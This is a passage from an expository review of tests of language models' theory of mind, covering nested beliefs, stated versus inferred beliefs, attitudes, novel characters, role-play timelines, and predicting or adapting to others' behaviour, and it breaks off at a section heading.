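Psychologists have made the same mistake with people. In *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) re-examined the claim that most adults can follow four or five levels of nested belief. One false statement in an earlier test had nine levels. Starting at either end of it and stopping early gives 16 shorter statements, of which 14 were also false, so a reader who gave up partway would usually have been right to call the full statement false.

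Wilson and colleagues wrote stories in which stopping the reasoning early mostly leads to a wrong answer. In one, a child's drawing moves from place to place while family members come and go, and the reader must say where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks it is. People chose from seven answers and could reread the story. They got 80% of fifth-order questions right on the old stories but only 17% on the new ones, where guessing would give 14%. In a second experiment, accuracy on the new stories rose from 15% to 45% when people could earn a £10 bonus, were encouraged to take their time, and worked up from the first-order question. People can apparently reason at this depth some of the time, but only with effort and help.

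Part of the difficulty is how quickly the possibilities multiply. With $A$ people, $L$ places and $R$ levels, Wilson and colleagues count

$$AL\,(AL-L)^{R-1}$$

possible combinations of mental states. Two people and two places give 4 at the first level and 64 at the fifth. Nobody has to consider them all to answer one question, but a reader can't tell while reading which chain the question will be about.

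Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) report more optimistic results in *Does reading words help you to read minds?* They found that students stayed above chance through seven levels, while GPT-3 kept up with them only through four. The students chose between two continuations of a story or judged one as true or false. The stories came from a 2015 study by O'Grady and colleagues. Wilson and colleagues had found that stopping early often gives the right answer on these stories too, so scoring above chance is weak evidence that someone followed all seven levels.

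You et al. wrote a new test, HopToM, in which every step of a question depends on a different event. They gave the test to four models without extended reasoning, and gave three of its stories to 20 people, who could not look back at the text. Answers were free-form.

| Order | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 69.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
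| 2 | 62.0% | 33.0% | 34.5% | 49.0% | 31.7% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 42.5% | 41.0% | 32.5% | 58.3% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 16.0% | 17.0% | 14.5% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 36.0% | 21.5% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 11.7% |

These scores don't establish a human limit, because people had to remember the story and there were only three stories. People scored much higher, at 41.7%, on fourth-order questions that allowed a shortcut. A shortcut may also explain the slight rise for two of the models at order 5. In these stories, as in the one about the keys, the answers to deeper questions come from earlier in the plot, so a model that names an early location will sometimes be right.

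With extended reasoning, the four models averaged 60.5% at order 4 and 57.9% at order 5, about three times their scores without it. The answer format mattered even more for Claude Opus 5.5. On the prose versions of the stories, including questions that allow shortcuts, its score rose from 34.0% with free answers to 92.4% with seven options, while GPT-6 Sol's rose only from 55.4% to 58.3%. Options let a model rule out wrong answers, so 92.4% may overstate Claude Opus 5.5's ability. But the 58-point difference also casts doubt on whether the low free-answer score reflects how well the model can follow nested beliefs.

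## Opinions, knowledge and feelings of characters and speakers

A question about nested beliefs can be hard, but its answer is a specific place, such as a drawer or a tin. Careful readers of the same story can disagree about what a character likes, wants or feels. Models also get many questions wrong even when the text states the belief outright.

A text may state a belief ("Mary believes the shop is open") or leave the reader to infer it, for example from Mary setting off with an empty shopping bag. A reader can report a stated belief by repeating it, but to infer one, the reader has to work out what Mary has seen and wants. Researchers have looked for this difference between stated and inferred beliefs inside language models.

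Reporting an opinion differs from endorsing it. "Mary thinks the curtains are horrible" is true if she thinks so, however nice the curtains are. Someone who says "The curtains are horrible" endorses her opinion. A model can confuse the two by endorsing an opinion it should only report, or by failing to report an opinion it would not endorse.

### Beliefs that speakers state

KaBLE is a test of whether models keep belief, knowledge and fact apart. Mirac Suzgun and James Zou of Stanford University led the study, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. They put 13,000 questions to 24 models. Some of the questions simply check facts, while others are about what a speaker or a third person believes or knows. In these three types, X stands for a statement that is clearly true or clearly false:

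| Question | Answer if X is true | Answer if X is false |
|---|---|---|
| I believe that X. Is it true that X? | Yes | No |
| I believe that X. Do I believe that X? | Yes | Yes |
| Mary believes that X. Does Mary believe that X? | Yes | Yes |

Suppose someone believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They are wrong about Australia, but the answer to "Do they believe Sydney is the capital?" is still yes.

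Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier group of models in *Belief in the Machine*. The models were 86% accurate on factual scenarios but significantly less accurate on false ones, particularly in questions about belief. They scored 80.7% on third-person tasks and 54.4% on first-person tasks. They also lacked a firm understanding that something must be true for a person to know it.

The newer models in the 2025 study were more than 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify…*. They still had trouble when a speaker put "I believe that" before a false statement. Ignorance of the facts can't explain this, because a model that didn't know the statement was false would have no reason to deny that the speaker believed it.

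A model gets the second question right by confirming that the speaker holds the belief, and wrong if it corrects the speaker instead. Some news coverage got the result backwards. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reports that the models "failed to correct the false belief". Correction may well be useful in medicine or mental health care, but a model has to recognise what a patient believes before it can challenge that belief.

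### Helping the speaker or misreading the question

A model may understand the question and still answer "No" to correct the speaker. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested this possibility on the second question in the table. They used ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families.

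The basic prompt doesn't tell the model to ignore whether X is true, so the answer "No" may be an attempt to help by signalling that X is false. It is still the wrong answer about the speaker's belief. A person would probably say, "Yes, you do, but the capital is Canberra," which isn't possible when the only options are "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable".

Nguyen and Salim therefore added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. These are the average accuracies when X was false:

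| Speaker's words | No instruction | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models answer whether X is true when asked whether the speaker believes it. Telling the models not to fact-check removed more than 60% of the errors in the first row, so most of those errors didn't come from an inability to report a belief.

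That instruction would also stop a model that was correcting people on purpose, so the last column can't separate confusion from helpfulness. The "Permitted" column is more informative. A model that was correcting the speaker on purpose should do so at least as often once it had permission, but accuracy rose in every row. This favours confusion, though the gains were small for some verbs. Perhaps mentioning fact-checking as an option made it clearer that the question was about something else.

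The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. In 42.9% of a sample, the models mainly checked whether X was true. When X was false, they were right 25.1% of the time if they reasoned this way and 75.8% of the time otherwise.

A weakness of the design is that "Yes" is always the right answer, so a model that repeats whatever the speaker says would score 100%. An instruction not to check facts may encourage this repetition. Nguyen and Salim suggest adding questions such as "Do I *not* believe X?" to future tests.

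They did guard against a bias towards "Yes" in another experiment, which changed the models' attention. Attention is a set of weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the one the model is processing, much like the weights in the memory network of 2017. If $s_j$ is the score for token $j$ before the model turns scores into weights, the researchers changed the weight to

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(s_j + \alpha c_j)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k + \alpha c_k)}$$

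where $c_j$ is 1 for tokens in the claim X and 0 for all others. With $\alpha = -2$, each claim token's share shrinks to about 14% of its former size relative to the other tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy from 59% to 71% when the question was whether the speaker believed a false claim. When the question was whether the claim was true, accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model had not just become more inclined to say yes. The other nine models showed little or no consistent benefit.

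The speaker's verb also affects accuracy, as "thinks" did in the stories about moved objects. With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when X was true than when it was false, and with "am certain", 49 points more accurate. With "seriously doubt", they were 14 points less accurate when X was true. This fits the idea that the models judge whether the speaker is right, since someone who doubts a true statement is wrong.

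"Vaguely remember" produced the largest gap, 50 points, but the answer key is debatable here. Many people use "remember" as a factive verb, meaning that someone can only remember things that are true. In this usage, a person can think they remember Sydney being the capital of Australia, but they can't actually remember it. A model that answers "No" may be following this usage, which could be why accuracy with "vaguely remember" was still only 62% when the prompt forbade fact-checking.

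### Inferring an attitude

*OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) requires the reader to infer an attitude that the story never states. The researchers thought the characters in older tests were too simple for such questions, since they had no preferences and no reason to move anything. With the help of GPT models, the researchers wrote 696 stories and gave each character a preference, a personality and a belief about the other character's preference.

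In a simplified example, Sam loves rubber ducks, but Amy thinks he hates them. They both notice one in a bucket. Amy is considerate and wants to spare Sam the sight of it, so she moves the duck to her backpack. Sam sees her do it, without her knowing. The task is to say whether Sam feels positive, neutral or negative about what she did.

The expected answer is "negative", because Sam knows that Amy has taken the duck he loves but doesn't know that she meant well. A reader who answers "positive" has used information that Sam doesn't have. The question therefore depends on what the character knows as much as a false-belief item does, and it also requires some understanding of how people feel when someone takes their things.

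Xu and colleagues scored the answers by macro-averaged F1, which weights the three possible answers equally, even if one is rare. On attitudes, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.544, against 0.328 for random guessing. Training a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on these stories raised its score to 0.978 on whether a character thinks the object is still in its original place, but only to 0.547 on attitudes. Step-by-step reasoning also helped GPT-4 Turbo far more with locations than with attitudes.

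Many errors matched the personality of the character who moved the object. When GPT-4 Turbo mistook a positive attitude for a negative one, that character was inconsiderate or negativistic (inclined to oppose others) in more than 95% of cases. The model seems to have predicted that observers would dislike anything an unpleasant character did, even when they would welcome it. The 95% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many stories with a positive answer had such a character.

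People can disagree about attitudes, so Xu and colleagues made the contrast between what the observer likes and what the other character does as strong as possible. Three people then independently answered questions about 100 of the stories. The human score, which measures how well the three agreed with one another, was 0.862 for attitudes and 0.990 for a character's own belief about location. A model could therefore score somewhat below 1 on attitudes simply because people disagree about the answers, but GPT-4 Turbo scored much too far below the human figure for that to be the whole explanation. Saxena and colleagues were still using the attitude questions in October 2026.

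### Characters in novels

Readers of a novel judge a character partly by what happened hundreds of pages earlier. In *The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test called CharToM from 20 classic novels to measure how much knowing these earlier events helps. They collected readers' notes from reading apps and kept those that explained a character's beliefs, intentions, emotions or desires. They used GPT-4o to help turn the notes into 1,035 questions, which people with a background in literature checked.

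One question comes from Balzac's *Father Goriot*. At dinner, Vautrin fills the glasses of Eugène and Goriot, pours a few drops into his own, then complains that the wine is corked. The question is why he fills their glasses first. According to the answer key, he is flattering them to make sure his "business" does not fall through. GPT-4o chose the option that he was testing their reaction to the wine to decide whether to involve them in his secret plans.

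But the answer key doesn't describe the scene very well. In the novel, the wine is drugged. Vautrin has arranged for a rich man's son to die in a duel, and he wants Eugène asleep so that Eugène can't warn the family. That is also why Vautrin hardly drinks. The key is right that he is protecting his scheme, but flattery is a minor part of it at most, and none of the four options mentions the drug.

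Zhou and colleagues had two people who knew the books review 100 of the notes. The reviewers judged 80 accurate, 7 inappropriate, and 13 open to interpretation but consistent with the book. The researchers count those 13 as accurate, for a total of 93%. That is reasonable for a reader's note, but less so for a multiple-choice question with one right answer, because another option may fit the book just as well.

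Eight people with or working towards a PhD answered 150 of the questions in Chinese. One person who had read the book and one who had not answered each question, first with a short passage and then with about 2,000 more tokens of surrounding text:

| | Short passage | Longer passage |
|---|---|---|
| People who had read the book | 59.3% | 62.0% |
| People who had not | 41.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 47.3% | 42.0% |
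| o1 | 51.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0% | 48.7% |

People clearly did better when they knew the book. It is less clear how far the models lag behind them. On the short passages, DeepSeek-R1 got only eight fewer answers right than the people who had read the books, which could be chance. On the longer passages, it got 20 fewer. People improved with more text while all three models got worse, although these novels were probably in the models' training data. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may be poor at connecting distant paragraphs, or may base their answers largely on memorized material from the books and reviews.

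Even the people who knew the books gave answers that were marked wrong on more than a third of the questions. Only one of these readers answered each question, so some of those answers may have been defensible readings, as with FANToM.

Beliefs were no harder than other mental states here. On the longer English passages, GPT-4o scored 54.7% on beliefs, 51.4% on intentions, 51.8% on emotions and 55.0% on desires. *EvolvTrip* (2025) introduces a similar set of questions on 20 literary works and a method for recording how each character's mental states change during the plot.

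### Playing a character partway through the plot

A model that plays a character from a novel it knows in full must not reveal things the character hasn't learned yet. When it speaks as Harry Potter, it has to represent Harry's opinions correctly, though it doesn't endorse them by doing so. In *TimeChara*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) interviewed models playing 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, each at a fixed point in the plot.

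In one item, the model plays Hermione at Christmas in her first year, and an interviewer asks whether she saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak that day. She wasn't there, so the model should say no, while a model playing Ron at the same moment should say yes. A model playing first-year Harry shouldn't be able to name his future wife. Some questions contain a deliberate error, such as asking how Harry came to be in Slytherin. The model should correct the interviewer, because Harry knows he is in Gryffindor.

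The answers in this test are less open to dispute than those in CharToM, because they depend on when an event happened and who was present. GPT-4 extracted the scenes and participants from the books, and the researchers then filtered the items by hand. GPT-4 Turbo judged the models' free-form answers using a note of what the character should know. The researchers also judged 300 answers themselves and found that GPT-4 Turbo was more accurate with the note than without it.

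The table gives results for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on a sample of 600 questions. For the last column, the model first worked out separately when the event happened and whether the character was there, then received a hint based on those conclusions.

| What the character should do | GPT-4o | With separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Show no knowledge of a later event | 46.0% | 94.5% |
| Recognise that they were absent | 74.0% | 84.0% |
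| Remember an event they attended | 90.0% | 83.0% |
| Answer other questions about the past | 65.5% | 68.5% |

Helpfulness is a poor explanation for the low score in the first row because the prompt, unlike KaBLE's basic question, specified exactly what to leave out, including any fact from after the chosen moment. GPT-4o usually had the information it needed, since it could place the events in the plot when that was a separate task, but it often failed to apply that information while speaking as the character. The wording of some questions may have made this harder. For example, "Tell me your feelings when…" implies that the event has already happened, and a model may accept that premise.

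Giving a model more of the book can make it perform worse. When Ahn and colleagues let GPT-4 Turbo retrieve passages from anywhere in the series, its score on events after the character's point in the story fell from 46.5% to 33.5%. The score rose to 50.0% when the system retrieved only passages from before that point.

### Belief among other mental states

Two broader tests cover belief alongside feelings, desires, intentions and knowledge. For the earlier one, *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,860 questions in Chinese and English, covering eight tasks from psychology and 31 abilities. In one story, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him. The first question is how Mike is likely to feel, and the natural answer is proud. The second is why he feels guilty instead, and one of the four answer choices is that his brother has been working constantly to pay for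 his lessons.

The November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 75.3% across the eight tasks, compared with 85.4% for 20 graduate students. But it did better than the students on the false-belief task, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the large number of published examples and the fixed pattern of the stories. A high score on false-belief stories is therefore a poor measure of how well a model understands people in general.

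To settle the answer key, one author answered the questions another had written. The two discussed any disagreement, and a third author joined in if they couldn't resolve it. Agreement after these discussions was 99.4%. The students, who had no such discussions, chose a different answer from the key about 15% of the time.

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) expanded the range to 46 tasks and 8,513 questions, and tested 22 models released between 2023 and late 2025. Llama 2 models scored between 45% and 55% overall, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max passed 80%. Most scores for emotions, desires and non-literal language such as sarcasm were between 80% and 95%. Scores for belief and knowledge differed much more between strong and weak models. Questions about what another person perceives were the hardest, with a median score of about 20%.

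Guessing would give 25% on those perception questions, so the models must have favoured particular wrong answers. They may have described the scene from the wrong person's viewpoint. But the category contains only two tasks, and at least one requires the model to work out a spatial layout from a written description. A low score there could reflect poor spatial reasoning more than difficulty tracking what other people perceive.

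Within the belief category, models did about 15% worse on second-order beliefs than on first-order ones. Some of that gap may come from the questions. Two trained annotators answered each item independently, and they agreed on 96% of the questions about a mistaken location but only 72% of those about second-order beliefs. Another expert reviewed items where the annotators had reported a problem or disagreed with GPT-5.1's proposed answer, and revised or discarded the faulty ones. GPT-5.1 also wrote most of the questions, which may have given it an advantage over other models.

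One of GPT-5.1's weak results was on the See-Know task, which is especially relevant to belief tracking because it tests whether a model understands that people learn things by perceiving them. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on this task but 96% on questions about hidden emotions, which children generally master later. Tong and colleagues think models may learn to talk about feelings from the huge amount of text about them without acquiring the simpler understanding that children get from looking at things. Their prompt told every model to give only the letter of its answer, with no explanation or reasoning, so 62% may underestimate how well GPT-5.1 does when it reasons first.

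## Using a character's belief to predict and judge action

Sally looks for the marble in the basket because she thinks it is there, and nobody would blame her for that. A model can report a belief like hers correctly and still predict the wrong action. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a personal assistant that has read about a growth hormone in a restaurant's burgers. Its user, a professional athlete, often eats there and hasn't heard about the hormone. If the assistant expects him to refuse the burgers anyway, it may not warn him.

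### Three questions about one story

Gu and colleagues tested models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

1. Awareness: is Mary likely to know about the mould? (No.)
2. Behaviour: will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. Judgement: Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

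The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", so a model has to infer that shoppers can't see into a Pringles can. Other stories involve second-hand goods with hidden faults, locked phones, and cheating that nobody witnessed. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that three annotators approved on every point.

The table shows nine of the 21 models. Guessing would give 50% on each question. The last four are reasoning models.

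| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

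GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in the revised paper. It did worse on behaviour and judgement than o1-preview, which is a year older.

Scores far below 50% can't come from guessing. Llama 3.1 405B called the action unreasonable in 90% of the stories, although it had recognised in nearly all of them that the character didn't know about the problem.

The judgement question is somewhat ambiguous, since "reasonable" could mean sensible given what Mary knows or sensible given the mould. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three strong models, and none scored above 30%. They also asked people the questions about 50 of the stories. People's accuracy fell much less from awareness to judgement than the models' did, so they evidently took the question as intended. The behaviour question doesn't have this ambiguity, and most models did badly on it too.

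A more serious weakness is that the character is unaware in every story, so the right answer about awareness is always "no" and the right judgement is always "reasonable". A model that answered "no" every time would score 100% on awareness. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, may have done roughly this, since it scored 91.8% on awareness while the 3-billion-parameter version scored only 62.1%. Gu and colleagues deliberately used only false beliefs, but true-belief controls would have shown whether a model distinguishes aware characters from unaware ones. High awareness scores may therefore overstate what some models understand, though this can't explain the low scores on behaviour, where the answers differ from story to story.

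GPT-5 can predict what a mistaken person will do when the story is familiar. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers for an object that someone had moved. GPT-5 gave close to 100% to the container where the character believed the object to be. The experiment copied one from 2007 by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, in which adults who knew the object's real location sometimes let that knowledge affect their estimates. GPT-5 showed no such bias. Its difficulty with SimpleToM is therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to predict actions from beliefs. GPT-5 may have difficulty because nothing in a story about groceries indicates that belief matters.

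### What reminders recover

Gu and colleagues then gave three models various kinds of help. Each cell gives accuracy on behaviour, then on judgement.

| Help | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5%, 15.3% | 58.2%, 10.0% | 67.0%, 24.9% |
| Instruction to think step by step | 62.8%, 39.2% | 57.2%, 35.2% | 77.2%, 39.4% |
| Reminder of the model's own answer about awareness | 82.8%, 42.2% | 89.5%, 25.8% | 96.9%, 84.1% |
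| Instruction to think step by step about who is aware of what | 87.4%, 86.7% | 87.5%, 79.9% | 92.7%, 77.8% |
| Both of the last two | 93.5%, 94.7% | 94.9%, 90.7% | 96.9%, 96.5% |

The reminder only states what the model has already worked out, yet it raised accuracy in predicting behaviour by about 30 points. These models can evidently use a character's ignorance to predict an action, but often don't unless the prompt draws attention to it.

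Just encouraging a model to reason helps less because its reasoning may leave out what the character knows. In one story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox but can't see the venomous snake inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour's main concern would be safety, and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control. The right answer was that the neighbour would offer to help carry the toolbox.

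However, an instruction to think about awareness could work partly by making models favour the "unaware" answer, since every character is unaware. Ruling this out would require giving the same instruction with stories in which Mary can see the mould.

Saxena and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on three small open models to find out whether the models lacked the ability or failed to use it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. Adding a brief round of training on a related question and its answer, just before the test question, raised it to 69.7%. So a good part of the failure was recoverable. But help with one use of a belief doesn't necessarily carry over to another. When the prompt instead included a related question and its answer, accuracy on behaviour rose to 66.0%, while accuracy on judgement fell from 26.2%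 to 14.0%.

The size of the gap depends on the method. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the same Llama model scored 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement.

### Testing for a causal model of minds

If a model can say what Mary knows without using it to predict what she does, its answers may not come from a single understanding of how minds work. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, take the word "theory" literally. On their definition, having a theory of mind means having a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. Such a model should be:

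- coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way;
- abstract, working the same way in different settings;
- consistent, so that the mental states it infers from an action would also lead it to predict that action.

It doesn't have to resemble a human theory of mind, or even be correct.

In the first task, Jason stands in a room beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes one or both fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. Nine combinations of contents, nine of beliefs and three of preferences gave 243 versions.

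A sensible Jason crosses the room only if he thinks that the box has nothing he likes and the basket does. If he likes only apples, this is true of two of the nine combinations of beliefs, and the same goes for oranges. If he likes both fruits, it never happens. The basket is therefore the right answer in

$$\frac{2+2+0}{9 \times 3} \approx 15\%$$

of versions, and the box in the other 85%. GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with this full rule, and less well with simpler rules that left out beliefs, desires or distance. They also agreed better with it than with always choosing the box. Muchovej and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o might be coherent.

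They then moved the problem to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, each is action, romance or both, and the character has beliefs about the genres and likes one or both of them. Every version of the fruit problem has an exact counterpart here, with waiting in place of walking. A model that applied the same principles to both should give matching answers. These are the correlations between GPT-4o's answers in the two settings, where 1 would be a perfect match:

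| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| The character's beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| The character's desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

The correlation for actions can be low even when GPT-4o's answers match on most questions, because the nearer option is right so often. Suppose GPT-4o had answered every fruit question correctly but chosen the later film in only 9 of the 36 cases where it should have. Its answers would still match in 216 of 243 cases, or 89%, but the correlation would be about 0.47. Missing most of those 36 cases would still be a real failure, because they are the ones in which beliefs and desires change the answer.

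The two settings also may not be equivalent. Someone may happily wait 85 minutes for a better film, or find that wait far worse than walking 50 steps. Muchovej and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people, because they wanted to allow for a theory of mind unlike ours, so we don't know how closely people's answers would match.

The researchers tested consistency by giving GPT-4o an action and asking for the beliefs or desires behind it. They used Bayes' rule to calculate which mental states its own action predictions implied, and compared these with its answers. They also used a more lenient check that doesn't assume Bayesian reasoning. For example, if GPT-4o inferred that someone who chose the later film likes action films, the researchers looked up which film it had predicted for a person with that preference and the same beliefs. If it had predicted the later film, the inference counted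 as consistent, even if it seemed odd. GPT-4o did not reach near-perfect agreement on either check in either setting.

The results count against GPT-4o having a single, reliable causal model that it applies in both directions. Muchovej and colleagues go further and say that its predictions are "unrelated" to its inferences, but a lack of near-perfect agreement between the two doesn't establish that.

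They tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024, and scored its immediate answers by their probabilities. They expect other language models to do similarly, because such models struggle to recover causal structure from statistical patterns, but they did not test this. GPT-4o's results may also not apply to its successors. In the experiment based on Birch and Bloom's, GPT-4o gave the right container a probability of only 43% in one condition and about 77% in others, whereas GPT-5 was almost perfect in all of them. Nobody has reported giving GPT-5 the tests of abstractness and consistency, so we don't know whether it would pass them.

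### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In these studies the model only observes the characters. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests for language models should also measure how a model uses its predictions when it has to act. It calls predicting another agent's behaviour literal theory of mind, and adapting sensibly to that agent functional theory of mind. With people, we assume that literal theory of mind leads to functional theory of mind.

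Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always plays the same move. Anyone who notices that the partner always plays rock should keep playing paper. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Riemer and colleagues measure adaptation by regret, the average number of points per round that a player loses compared with the best possible play:

$$\text{regret per round} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

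Here $r_t$ is the player's score in round $t$, $r_t^{*}$ is the score from the best play, and $T$ is 100. Playing at random gives an average score of 0 and so a regret of 1. The researchers also calculated the regret each model would have had if it had acted on its own predictions. For comparison, they included a small program that counts past moves and learns from its scores.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed its predictions | Actual regret |
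|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Although Llama 2 predicted the partner's move almost every time, it played little better than random. Random play is the standard game-theoretic strategy against an opponent who might exploit any pattern, but it misses the chance to beat one whose play never changes.

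The distilled DeepSeek model, a smaller reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, had the opposite problem. It played almost perfectly but often mispredicted the partner. It also did badly, with a regret of 0.91, when the partner's moves depended on the model's.

Another result suggests that models don't always fail because they misunderstand the partner. Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.44 when it answered in a question-and-answer format. When the researchers told it what the partner was about to play, its regret was still 0.24, even though choosing paper against a known rock requires no understanding of the partner. Stressing that it should maximise its score lowered this to 0.15. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to reasoning over long records of past rounds.

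Newer models do much better at this game. According to *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), frontier models won more often than people did against 15 computer opponents and could beat more complex ones.

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven frontier models on cooperation in a simulated house. Each agent has some private information, may be barred from certain rooms, and can send only a few messages, so the agents have to work out who needs to be told what. At the end, each agent also answers a question about what another agent knows. To make sure the tasks were feasible, the researchers discarded any that agents couldn't complete even when they all had full information.

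No model succeeded in all three of its attempts at any hard task, while the models correctly answered an average of 45.0% of the questions about knowledge. This comparison exaggerates the gap because only the task figure requires three successes in a row. GPT-5.4 completed 3.3% of its attempts at hard tasks and correctly answered 44.2% of the questions. Its score on the questions would be 15.0% if it had to answer correctly three times in a row. Low scores on the hard tasks were also to be expected because the program that wrote them worked mainly from examples that current models had failed.

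On the standard tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures. Gemini Pro completed 39.2% of its attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions. Models therefore do not always describe a partner's knowledge better than they act on it.

### Four standards for having theory of mind

Whether a model has theory of mind depends partly on which of these abilities we require. Llama 2 predicts well but adapts badly, and the distilled DeepSeek model does the reverse.

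The simplest standard for judging whether a model tracks beliefs is whether it answers correctly, which is also the standard psychologists use with children. But a model can reach the right answers through a shortcut. The dispute over altered stories is largely about this possibility, and a model that always said "no" would do well on SimpleToM's awareness question. Researchers can use controls to rule out particular shortcuts, but only those they have thought of.

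Consistency is harder to achieve by relying on a cue, because a cue that gives the right answer to one question often gives the wrong answer to another. FANToM's "All" score and SimpleToM's sequence of questions both use this idea. But the volunteers' results on FANToM showed that people aren't fully consistent either. Gu and colleagues also cite work by the psychologist Ian Apperly in which adults often made mistakes when they had to act on what another person could and couldn't see. It would be fairer to compare a model's contradictions with people's on the same items than to require that it have none. Consistent answers can also be wrong. For example, a model that treated every character as knowing everything would answer that Mary is aware of the mould, that she will report it, and that paying was unreasonable.

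Muchovej and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires a causal model. This standard is appealing because a system with such a model should make sensible judgements even in situations unlike its training data. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* points out that this is only one account of how people understand each other, so a language model could use the same computations as people without having a theory in this sense. People may not rely much on a causal model anyway. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) concludes that such a model matters less in persuasion as the situation becomes more natural. Riemer and colleagues add that a system without an explicit model of other minds can, in principle, behave in all the same ways as a system with one. It might not learn to do so equally well from limited experience, though.

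Useful adaptation is the most practical standard for a system that acts on someone's behalf, but success doesn't prove that the system understands minds. The counting program adapted to its partner far better than Llama 2 did, and nobody would say that it understands minds. Failure is also hard to interpret, since a model may track its partner's beliefs correctly and still plan badly. Some uses of theory of mind don't involve adapting to anyone. Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction can be enough when a system only informs people's decisions. It can also be enough for understanding a story, since a reader can't stop Romeo from drinking the poison.

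## Where the error arises: reading, state tracking or belief inference

Suppose Lena watches Omar put the keys in a tin and then leaves. Omar moves the keys to a cupboard, and a model answers that Lena will look in the cupboard. The model may have misread an event, for instance by treating Omar's move as happening before Lena left. It may have understood each event but lost track of where people and things were. Or it may have tracked all this correctly and still drawn the wrong conclusion about what Lena believes. The wrong answer is the same in each case, so researchers tell the causes apart by doing part of the work for the model and seeing how much it improves.

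### A program that keeps the record

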